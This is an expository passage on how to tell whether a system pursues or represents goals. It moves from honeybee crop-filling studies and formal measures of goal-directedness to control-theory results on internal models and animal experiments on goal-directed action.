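Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, made this comparison with real bees. They trained 12 marked foragers to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive, each holding one microlitre of sugar solution and refilled after every visit. They used a sliding cover to control how long each bee had to fly about before she could land on the next flower. The average time ranged from about 4 seconds for one bee to about 50 seconds for another.

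Their model resembles the invented example. A bee that visits N flowers makes N − 1 flights between them. If each flight lasts τ seconds, these flights use:

a₀ × (N − 1) × τ + a × w × τ × N(N − 1)/2

Here a₀ is the power an unloaded bee needs to fly, w is the load she gains at each flower, and a is the extra power she needs per unit of load. She carries one flower's nectar on her first flight, two flowers' on the next and so on, so the loads add up to N(N − 1)/2. From earlier measurements, Schmid-Hempel and colleagues estimated that each extra milligram raises the power needed to fly by about 1 per cent. A full crop held the nectar of about 55 flowers. By their figures this nectar weighs about 66 mg, nearly as much as the bee, and would raise the power needed by about two thirds.

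They also accounted for travelling, drinking and the time a forager spends unloading in the hive. They then calculated the best load for two currencies, net rate and energetic efficiency, which is the net gain divided by the energy spent. Efficiency equals the total gain divided by the energy spent, minus 1, so efficiency and that ratio are greatest at the same load.

With 20 seconds between flowers, a bee that maximised efficiency should have gone home after 19 flowers, and one that maximised net rate should have filled her crop. The bees' loads were close to the efficiency predictions. When Schmid-Hempel and colleagues made a separate prediction for each bee, the loads differed significantly from the net-rate predictions (t = 8.54, p < 0.001) but not from the efficiency predictions (t = 0.43).

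The evidence against net rate is stronger than the evidence for efficiency. Twelve bees are too few to reveal a small mismatch, and the line that best fitted the results was:

observed flowers = 0.66 × predicted flowers + 8.3

By this line, a bee that the efficiency model predicts will visit 10 flowers would visit about 15, and one predicted to visit 40 would visit about 35. The bees changed their loads with the spacing of the flowers, but less than the model predicts.

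Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggest that a bee can do only a limited amount of flying in her life, because her flight metabolism deteriorates with use. If the colony can also raise only a limited number of workers in a season, it collects more food when each one uses her flying efficiently. This could explain why a bee would save energy even if she could bring in food faster by using more.

Suppose a bee in the invented example can spend 1,000 units of energy in her life. An efficient bee, which visits 20 flowers per trip, makes 250 trips in 20,000 seconds and brings home a net 4,000 units. A fast bee, which visits 69 flowers per trip, makes about 50 trips in 9,000 seconds and brings home about 2,500. But if every bee died after 9,000 seconds, the fast bee would still bring home about 2,500 units and the efficient one only 1,800. The better currency therefore depends on whether a bee's foraging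 is limited by the energy she can spend or by the time she has.

Later studies of foraging bees have usually assumed that the bees maximise efficiency, according to Higginson and Gilbert (2004), although researchers typically also regard the rate of gain as important. Efficiency predicts part-filled crops only if carrying nectar takes energy. Without the 0.0025n² term in the invented example, energy gained divided by energy used is n / (1 + 0.1n). This keeps rising with n, so the efficient bee should fill her crop too.

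*Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* questions whether bees use more energy when they carry more nectar. Among bees with the same weight in their crops, metabolic rate was higher when the food source supplied more sugar, so something other than weight may explain the rise. The study concludes that the efficiency hypothesis "loses support". However, the study describes an increase during visits to the food source, whereas the 1985 model assumes that a load takes extra energy only in flight, so the two may be compatible. If carrying nectar took no extra energy, neither efficiency nor net rate would explain the part-filled crops.

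Josué Núñez suggested another explanation, that bees go home early to exchange information with other workers. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues did not test this, because they wanted to see how much energy alone could explain. Their results don't rule out a simple time limit either. Bees spent an average of 12 seconds at each flower, they report, so a bee that left after ten minutes would visit about 38 flowers spaced 4 seconds apart, 19 spaced 20 seconds apart and 10 spaced 50 seconds apart. The efficiency model, with average values for everything else, gives about 49, 19 and 8. The line fitted to the bees' actual loads gives about 40, 21 and 14, so a ten-minute limit matches it at least as well as the efficiency model does.

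Selection might have made bees efficient by giving them a time limit. The two explanations lead to different predictions about the load when the flowers are farther from the hive. In the invented example, if the energy used on the journey rises from 1 to 4, the most efficient load doubles from 20 flowers to 40, whereas a time limit in the patch would leave the load unchanged. Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986), in *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, later examined travel time and nectar flow.

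### A goal for every behaviour

The crop study compared two currencies using measured times and estimated costs. An observer who can attribute any goal and any beliefs about the surroundings has far more freedom. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use a simple mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance to investigate how much this freedom allows.

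They describe a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each output after every possible history of inputs and outputs. The observer then attributes a "teleo-environment" to the system. This is an imagined environment that reacts to the system's outputs, together with a success signal that may occur at any step. The environment stands for what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings, and the signal for what it supposedly wants. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher chance of producing at least one success. It is uniquely optimal if every other policy has a lower chance.

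McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same output. One can construct a suitable teleo-environment for any deterministic policy by making success impossible once the system departs from that policy. For example, suppose that every possible input can occur, and that the system has a one-in-ten chance of success at each step as long as it has never departed from the policy, and no chance afterwards. A system that follows the policy will eventually succeed, but a system with any other policy might depart from it before succeeding.

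This method works even for a stone. If its possible outputs are moving and staying still, and it always stays still, one can attribute to it the belief that a single movement would be disastrous.

To prove the converse, McGregor and colleagues treat a policy that involves chance as a mixture of deterministic policies. Its probability of success is an average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, every policy in it must be optimal too, so the mixture is not uniquely optimal. It can still be trivially optimal, for instance if success is certain whatever the system does.

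The full proof is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which also shows that a policy involving chance can be the only optimal one for a system with limited abilities. In a simple version of a known puzzle, a driver needs the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both exits. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his chance of taking the second is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half, so the best he can do without a memory is toss a coin at each exit.

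The theorem shows that every deterministic system without such limits is optimal for some goal, so optimality for some goal can't serve as a test of agency. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't rank attributions. They suspect that attributing the belief "I must do exactly this" would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent, and that studying agents with limited abilities might provide a ranking.

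To construct the attribution that works for the stone, an observer must already know what the system would do in every situation, so the attribution can't predict anything new. By contrast, the efficiency model used a few measurements to predict how many flowers a bee would visit at spacings from 4 to 50 seconds. One way to rank attributions is by how much they explain relative to how much information the observer has to supply.

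### Ranking by simplicity

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways to describe a system. A device description lists how the system responds to its inputs. An agent description gives a goal, from which the observer works out what the system should do. Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal odds at the start and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

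Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions considered, and D is the same average for the device descriptions.

In the most general version, these averages give more weight to simpler descriptions. A description of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. This avoids attributing a fear of moving to the stone, because a goal of doing exactly what the system does takes about as long to write down as the list of responses, and so has no advantage over a device description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short.

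Orseau and colleagues tested the approach on a marker moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. They did not weight descriptions by length in these tests. The agent descriptions had four equally likely goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for some mistakes. The device descriptions related each move to the previous move and to what was directly in front of the marker. In the results below, a lower number means the description gave the movement a higher probability.

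| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probability. For the straight path, the difference is 6.85, so the path was about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but an agent description was still better because the balloon was hard to reach.

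Some of the results depended on which descriptions Orseau and colleagues allowed. One marker set off towards a balloon and then turned towards another. It scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a fixed goal, and since lower scores meant a better fit, it looked like a device. When they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, its agent score fell to 30.3 and it looked like an agent. The method has no third category, so the random marker came out as a device with a probability of 92 per cent, even though neither kind of description predicted it well.

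Weighting descriptions by length also causes difficulties. A device description can imitate any agent by including a general planning method, which adds only a fixed number of bits. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute, which would count against such imitation. But the penalty would not apply to the planning in agent descriptions, so it could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals. The formula gives a definite answer once someone has chosen the weights, but it provides no way to choose them.

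### Ranking by prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They describe the goal with a utility function, U, which gives each outcome a number. So as not to assume that the system is perfect at pursuing the goal, they consider every level of success it could have. At each level, they use the most random behaviour that achieves it, which adds as few other assumptions as possible. For a single decision, this means that:

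probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected U of the action)

When β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more and more likely. MacDermott and colleagues choose the β that best predicts what the system does and then calculate its "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG:

MEG = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

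If there are several decisions, they add up the terms for each one.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, which predicts exactly that rate. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess it is ln ½, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69. So does one that always runs away from the cheese, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give consistent avoidance a negative score instead.

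MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid where a system had to reach the opposite corner along the edge of a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the drop. When they made the system choose wrongly more often, the score fell from 2.4 to nearly zero. They then made the goal easier by widening it in steps from one square to four. The scores of systems that pursued it optimally went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and then 18.9. They explain the fall by saying that more policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing it. The small rise at the end doesn't fit this pattern.

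They also searched for the utility function that best predicted each system's behaviour. The scores for these functions stayed between about 32 and 35 however wide the goal was. The systems always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting only of those squares predicted their movements better than the real one did. The goal that best predicts behaviour can therefore be narrower than the goal the system was built to pursue.

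MEG can give a high score to an invented goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the utility function can refer to the system's own actions. They avoid this by defining goals in terms of outcomes, such as where the system ends up. A bee that always visited 19 flowers would score perfectly on the goal of visiting 19 flowers, but this would tell us much less than a good score on a goal defined by the energy she brings home.

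The score also depends on the situations in which the system is observed. For example, researchers needed a lamp to distinguish between the plankton's two possible goals, keeping the light steady and avoiding predators. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how behaviour changes after such interventions could distinguish true goals from those that fit the behaviour by coincidence.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a different ranking, based on how much more likely a policy is to result from choosing a reward at random and pursuing it almost optimally than from choosing a policy at random. In simulated worlds with ten states, policies scored higher if they seldom stayed in the same state and could reach more of the others. The observer doesn't have to name the goal but does have to choose which rewards to draw from.

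### What the observer contributes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a particular model fits a particular system.

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze with no cheese in it. Every route is equally good, so MEG is zero whether the mouse searches carefully or wanders about. They note that zero is then the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally directed at cheese. The example is less damaging if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese, but the experimenter can test this by adding some.

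Their point about how precisely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and all three goals would produce the same run. An experimenter can tell them apart by moving the piece, offering bread or feeding the mouse beforehand. But there are always finer distinctions, and the experimenter chooses which ones to test.

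Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MacDermott's measure assumes a single agent whose surroundings do not respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Biologists often face this situation, for example with plants whose roots share soil.

These arguments show that the observer chooses which goals to compare and how to describe them, but not that the observer decides the result. Although Schmid-Hempel and colleagues chose to compare efficiency with net rate, they did not choose whether the bees flew home with full crops. Two observers who agree on the candidate goals, the costs and the measure of fit should reach the same result.

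### What would count as a failed prediction

In the late 1970s the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked how their colleagues explained traits as adaptations. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, their most biting challenge was to the idea that every trait must result from natural selection. They also complained that when one adaptive explanation failed, biologists simply tried another. The same complaint about optimality models is that a modeller can keep changing the currency or adding constraints until the model fits.

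The crop study could look like an example, because net rate failed, efficiency did better, and a limit on flying then explained why efficiency should matter. Users of the marginal value theorem can do something similar. In *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil write that if an animal departs from the theorem's predictions, "other factors must be influencing its behavior". Unless someone names and tests those factors, no departure could count against the theory.

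The charge is partly correct. An experiment like the crop study can show that one combination of options, constraints and currency is wrong, but it does not test the general assumption that selection makes behaviour optimal, because a failure can always mean that the modeller chose the wrong combination. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* argues for particular, quantitative models of this kind and describes an experimental test of one.

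The net-rate model failed because it predicted full crops in nearly all the conditions, and the bees did not fill them. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues doubled and halved the metabolic rates in turn, and efficiency still fitted better. Leaving out the time in the hive brought the net-rate predictions closer to the observed loads, but efficiency still fitted significantly better. To defend net rate, someone would need to find a larger error in the costs or a constraint that the model leaves out.

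The efficiency model would also have been wrong if the bees had filled their crops however far apart the flowers were, or had collected more nectar as the gaps grew longer. It will still be wrong if carrying nectar doesn't increase the energy a bee uses in flight, which researchers can measure without counting the flowers bees visit.

The explanation for efficiency needs independent evidence that flying wears bees out. Without it, the limit on flying would be a constraint added only to make efficiency look sensible. If flying does wear bees out, those that fly more should lose the ability to forage at a younger age. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues cite a 1982 study by A. Neukirch as evidence that a bee's lifespan depends on how much she flies.

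The same applies if the currency changes with circumstances. Schmid-Hempel, Winston and Ydenberg (1993), in *Foraging of individual workers in relation to colony state*, argue that individual workers' behaviour should be integrated with the state of their colony. A researcher might therefore expect foragers from a starving colony to put speed before efficiency and carry fuller loads. To test this, they have to measure the colony's stores before predicting the loads. If they infer from full loads that the colony must be starving, no load could prove them wrong.

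## When reaching a goal does require a representation

A forager that flies home after 19 flowers might represent the goal of energetic efficiency, or just follow a timer. To find out which, we need to know what a representation does and then look for something inside her that does it. Some mathematicians and engineers have tried to make this search unnecessary by proving that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them.

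### What makes a state a representation

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that a state is a representation only if it does its job by standing for something, so that calling it a representation explains more than calling it a switch would. A reliable connection with an outside condition is not enough. A gun's firing pin moves whenever someone pulls the trigger, but nobody thinks it represents a finger. Ramsey argues that many of the "representations" in neuroscience are only relays by this standard.

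Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory explains what a sign stands for by how a system uses it. One mechanism produces the sign and another, the consumer, acts on it. The sign stands for the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that led selection to favour it. If the sign appears when that condition doesn't hold, the sign is wrong and the consumer usually fails. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts instead with an outcome that selection or learning has favoured and that the system achieves in a range of circumstances. The system's internal states are representations if they carry information that it uses to achieve that outcome.

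A thermostat fares poorly by Ramsey's standard because we can explain how its metal strip switches the heating without supposing that the strip represents anything. Millikan's and Shea's accounts are less demanding. On these accounts, if a designer's purpose can play the role of selection, the strip represents the current temperature and the dial, if there is one, represents the goal.

The waggle dance is a much better candidate for a representation. A recruit in a dark hive can't see the flowers, so the dance has to stand in for them, and she must retain something from it during the flight. The dance can also be wrong. Bees judge distance by how much scenery streams past their eyes, and in 2001 Harald Esch and colleagues reported that bees flying through a short tunnel with patterned walls danced as if they had flown much farther. Recruits then searched at the distance the dance indicated,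 where there was no food.

Millikan holds that a honeybee's dance both describes where the food is and directs the recruit to go there. On that reading, the dance represents the immediate goal of the recruit's flight as well as a fact about the world. It does not represent honey in the comb, winter or the survival of the colony.

Any conclusion about starch is conditional, because S and T, the molecules in the proposed models, are hypothetical. S would simply follow the amount of starch, much as the strip follows the temperature. But a leaf at midnight cannot detect a dawn six hours away, so T would have to stand in for the time left. It could also be wrong, as in the mutant whose fast clock made the starch run out about three hours early. By Shea's standard, and perhaps by Ramsey's, T would represent an approaching event. It still wouldn't represent the goal, because dividing the starch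 by the hours left leaves almost none at dawn, and nothing in the models specifies how much should remain.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that control requires a model comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They believed it meant that the brain must form models of its environment to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival.

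In their setup, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible. The measure of variation is entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

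*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. In one of them, the regulator tosses a coin between two responses that lead to different outcomes. One outcome then has a probability of 5/6 and the other 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the response that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy falls to zero. The same change lowers entropy in general, so the best regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It might still toss a coin between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude this as unnecessary complexity, which leaves a regulator that always gives the same response to the same state.

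The theorem proves only this. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are the system's states "seen through a mapping". But the mapping can send every state to the same response. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its door is shut. The best regulator keeps the door shut, and nobody could learn about the weather from it. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a regulator could also just copy the state of a very complicated system, which would make it a "model" without any account of how the system works.

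The theorem's assumptions are also restrictive. The regulator must see the system's state perfectly, and the probabilities of the states must be constant or change only slowly. A regulator counts as good if it keeps the entropy of the outcomes low, whichever outcomes those are, so a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would qualify. A worker bee cannot see the state of the whole colony, let alone the coming winter. Even if she could, the theorem would require only that she respond to each state in a fixed way, as she already does to cues.

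Such responses can correct for an error before it occurs, as in Conant and Ashby's example of a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in her brain makes her body produce more heat. But if icy air blows past her, her skin senses the cold and her body warms her blood before it can cool. A cue is enough to produce this reaction, even though it looks like foresight.

### The internal model principle

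Engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which dates from the 1970s. It applies to a controller that has to keep something on target while signals from outside keep changing. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version of it from four assumptions:

- From any starting point, the whole system settles into a pattern that the outside world drives.
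- Once it has settled, regulation is perfect.
- Outside influences affect the controller only when there is an error.
- The controller's states differ enough to distinguish the states of the outside world while regulation is perfect.

When the error is zero, the controller receives no new information, yet it must keep producing exactly the right response as the outside signals change. It can do so only if its own states change in step with those signals, so it must contain a faithful copy of how they develop.

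Heating a room is the simplest case. Suppose a room needs two kilowatts to stay at 20 degrees, and a heater supplies power in proportion to how far the room is below 20. At 20 degrees this heater is off, so the room settles at a lower temperature. Engineers fix this by adding an integrator, which increases the power while the room is too cold and holds it steady once the room reaches 20. The integrator is a model of a constant heat loss. If the heat loss varied over a daily cycle, the controller would need a component that could reproduce that cycle.

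The principle doesn't prove that a plant must have such a model, although its circadian clock looks like one because it keeps time through the night without any light to correct it. The plant leaves about 5 per cent of its starch unused, so its regulation isn't perfect, and no experiment has shown that its mechanism responds only to errors. The principle fits a bee's foraging even less well. In these proofs the environment receives no input from the controller, as Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. That is true of the sun, but not of a patch of flowers that bees are emptying.

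Baltieri and colleagues also find one of the standard assumptions "rather difficult to motivate". A commenter on *The Internal Model Principle*, a plain account of the proof, asked whether the theorem assumes its conclusion. Someone replied that this was largely right, but that the theorem's proponents claim real controllers meet the assumptions when they are working properly. If so, researchers would have to show that each organism meets the assumptions before they could use the theorem to infer that it has a model.

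### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, remove most of these assumptions by changing what it means to have a model. Their agent has internal states, each of which fixes an action, and sensor readings move it from one state to another. An observer specifies a "good set" of combinations of agent and environment states. The agent is a good regulator if the agent and environment never leave some subset of the good set once they are in it. By the theorem, an observer can then treat the agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates correctly and which always imply that its goal is met.

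A thermostat shows how to construct these beliefs. In an invented example, a room warms by one degree an hour when the heating is on and cools by one degree an hour when it is off. After each change, the thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees or below and off at 20 or above. The good set is 18 to 21 degrees.

| Heating | Temperatures from which the room stays between 18 and 21 | Belief an observer can attribute |
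|---|---|---|
| On | 18, 19, 20 | "It is between 18 and 20" |
| Off | 19, 20, 21 | "It is between 19 and 21" |

The thermostat's beliefs change as they should. If the heating is on and the thermostat "believes" that the room is between 18 and 20, an hour of heating will bring it to between 19 and 21. A reading of 20 or above then rules out 19, and the heating goes off. The new belief, between 19 and 21, is less precise than it could be but still true, which is acceptable because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. An observer could equally choose the smaller collection in which the room only alternates between 19 and 20, and would then attribute more precise beliefs to the same thermostat.

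The theorem covers any deterministic system that changes in discrete steps, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the model trivial. They would expect the model of a detective who eliminates suspects to reflect what the detective really knows. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. They also state that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. The theorem would also cover a surviving bee colony, with "alive" as its good set, but this doesn't show that any state in the colony does the job that Ramsey requires of a representation.

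### World models in agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), an AI research paper, examines agents that can pursue many goals. It defines a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to turn one state of the environment into another. Its result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations because the world is its own best model.

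They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, takes a goal as an input and always acts the same way in the same situation. For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that one can then work out the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

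√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that shaking a branch brings down a nut with a probability of 0.3. An experimenter asks the agent either to start with action A and get at most k nuts from 50 shakes, or to start with action B and get more than k. The chance of getting at most 14 nuts is 45 per cent, and the chance of getting at most 15 is 57 per cent. A perfect agent therefore switches from B to A when k reaches 15, and 15/50 is 0.3. The experimenter has learned the probability from the agent's choices, without shaking the branch. This goal has 101 steps, two for each shake and one for the opening action. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.07, or 0.02 with ten times as many shakes.

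Richens and colleagues tried a similar procedure on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered model still shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

They also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and those that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate. For an agent that sees the whole state, the guaranteed error in the example rises from 0.07 to about 0.11. Cifuentes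 also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

A bee storing nectar is far from meeting these conditions. Nobody can give her a different goal, such as storing at most 15 kilograms, and observe how her behaviour changes. The plant that flowers when the days shorten also has one task, which recurs every year, and responding to a threshold in day length is enough to accomplish it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that either has a world model.

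A bee's navigation is closer to what the theorem requires. A forager flies to many places in one landscape, and a recruit may fly to a place she has never visited. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal would need a world model if it had to solve varied either-or navigation problems at the first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill it. If they are right, the animal needs a model because its goals vary, and it would not need one for a single task, however well it performed.

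Even for an agent that meets every assumption, Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that its choices encode a world model, not that it uses the model to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent receives its goal as an input and acts on it. It therefore shows what such an agent must have learned about the world, but not when an organism needs to represent a goal.

### The same behaviour from different brains

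*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers could inspect every part of an evolved brain. The animats were simulated creatures in a world 16 units wide and 36 high, where blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. An animat gained fitness by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide. It had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. The researchers ran 50 separate populations, which started with no connections between the elements, through 60,000 generations of mutation and selection.

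Thirteen populations produced animats that never made a mistake. In six of them, the brain had recurrent connections, which let later elements influence earlier ones. In the other seven, signals only ran forwards. The two kinds were equally fit. An observer could say that both kinds try to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but neither this goal nor any other description of the task evolved inside them.

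Researchers have measured how much information the internal states of such brains hold about the blocks beyond what the sensors provide. A camera scores zero on this measure, however many pixels it has. Larger animats, with ten hidden elements, scored about 0.6 bits in a similar task, which is less information than the answer to one yes-or-no question can give. Albantakis adds that even this information may be available only to the researcher, since a correlation between a brain and the world does not show that the brain uses the information.

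More integrated brains evolved in a harder task, where animats had to catch blocks of sizes three and six and avoid sizes four and five. Albantakis argues that only an integrated brain is an entity for which anything could have meaning. Her argument depends on integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, but the result about behaviour does not. If different internal structures can produce perfect performance at a task, watching an organism do what it evolved to do won't reveal which structure it has, and an experimenter has to change something to find out.

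### Changing what the outcome is worth

Okasha sets out two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for goal-directed action. The action must depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome and on whether the action causes it.

Dickinson had tested the first with Christopher Adams in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill by injecting them with lithium chloride after they ate the pellets. When these rats next had access to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets. The lever produced no pellets during this test, so the rats could not have learned from pressing it that the result was now unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

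Adams reported in 1982 that the effect of the illness depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing. Practice had apparently turned an action guided by its outcome into a habit. As with the animats, watching the rats press the lever before the pellets lost their value would not have revealed the difference.

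Okasha thinks Dickinson's second criterion is too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which action causes what. That objection seems right if the criterion is meant as a definition. Meeting the criterion is still valuable evidence of such states, since the behaviour of an animal that meets it is hard to explain as a fixed response.

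Results from insects are less clear. In 2006 Bertram Gerber and Thomas Hendel reported that fruit-fly larvae trained to associate a smell with sugar crawled towards the smell on a plate without sugar, but not on a plate with as much sugar as in training. The larvae may compare the sugar they remember with the sugar they have, and search only if they could find more. That would be a modest representation of an outcome. But larvae would behave in much the same way if tasting enough sugar simply stopped them from following smells.

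Western scrub-jays seem to store food for a need they do not yet have. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues shut jays in one of two rooms each morning, so that each bird spent three mornings in each room. The birds always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pine nuts, which they could store in either room. They stored more in the room without breakfast. In another experiment, the birds got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog food in the other, and they tended to store in each room the food it lacked.

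No earlier reward could have taught the jays to do this, because they had not stored food in those rooms before. A tendency to store food wherever they had been hungry might explain the first experiment, but not the second, in which both rooms provided breakfast. A tendency to spread each kind of food evenly might explain the second. Whichever explanation is right, the jays used something they had learned about a particular place.

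### Squirrels, wasps and spiders

In 1963 Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt described squirrels that he had raised on liquid food, without nuts or soil. When first given nuts, they tried to bury them in a bare floor. They scratched at the floor, pushed the nut down with their snouts and made covering movements with their paws, though the nut remained in full view. A squirrel trying to hide the nut should have noticed that it had failed. The experiment shows that squirrels can perform the sequence without experience and without checking the result, though experienced squirrels may well represent where their nuts are.

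The *Sphex* wasp has become the standard example of mindless behaviour. The female drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a little way off while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre made one wasp repeat this about forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, among others, later used the example to illustrate how rigid an apparently purposeful animal can be.

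In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story back and found that most retellings had left out Fabre's tests on another colony. After two or three moves, those wasps took the cricket in without inspecting the burrow again. Later experimenters also found variation, so *Sphex* wasps are less rigid than their reputation suggests. Still, a wasp might skip the inspection because her response to the entrance weakens with repetition, which would require no representation of a stocked burrow.

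Spiders such as *Portia* must keep some information about their prey or the route when they take a detour that hides the prey from view. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 related species on top of a tower surrounded by water. Each spider could see two boxes, one with prey and one without, and could reach them only by climbing down and taking one of two walkways. After it left the tower it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to pass the wrong walkway first. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one. The rule about horizontal lines that Okasha describes could explain how a spider looking over the terrain picks out an unbroken route, but a rule that uses only what is in view at each moment can't explain how the spiders chose the right walkway after leaving the tower. The information they kept would be a representation of where to go, even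 if a simple scanning rule produced it.

### Which changes are informative

Reaching a goal from a new starting point, or despite a new disturbance, is little evidence that a system represents the goal. A leaf adjusts its use of starch when an experimenter turns off the lights four hours early, and a thermostat works in weather it has never been exposed to. A fixed rule can work in any situation where its cues still indicate the same things as before.

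Separating the cue from the outcome, as a lamp over the plankton does, is more informative because it shows what the animal is responding to. But it can't rule out a represented goal, because an animal that represented safety and wrongly believed that light meant danger would sink under the lamp just as one with a fixed response would.

The best evidence that an animal represents a goal comes from changing the value of an outcome, or which action leads to it, while leaving the familiar cues in place. An animal that represents the outcome and how to get it can change its behaviour at the first opportunity, while one acting from habit has to learn again from the new results. The animal must have had a chance to learn about the change, which makes it very hard to test whether honeybees represent winter when they store honey. An experimenter can make sugar pellets worthless to a rat by pairing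 them with illness, but a summer worker bee has never eaten stored honey in winter, so the experimenter can't make that experience unpleasant.

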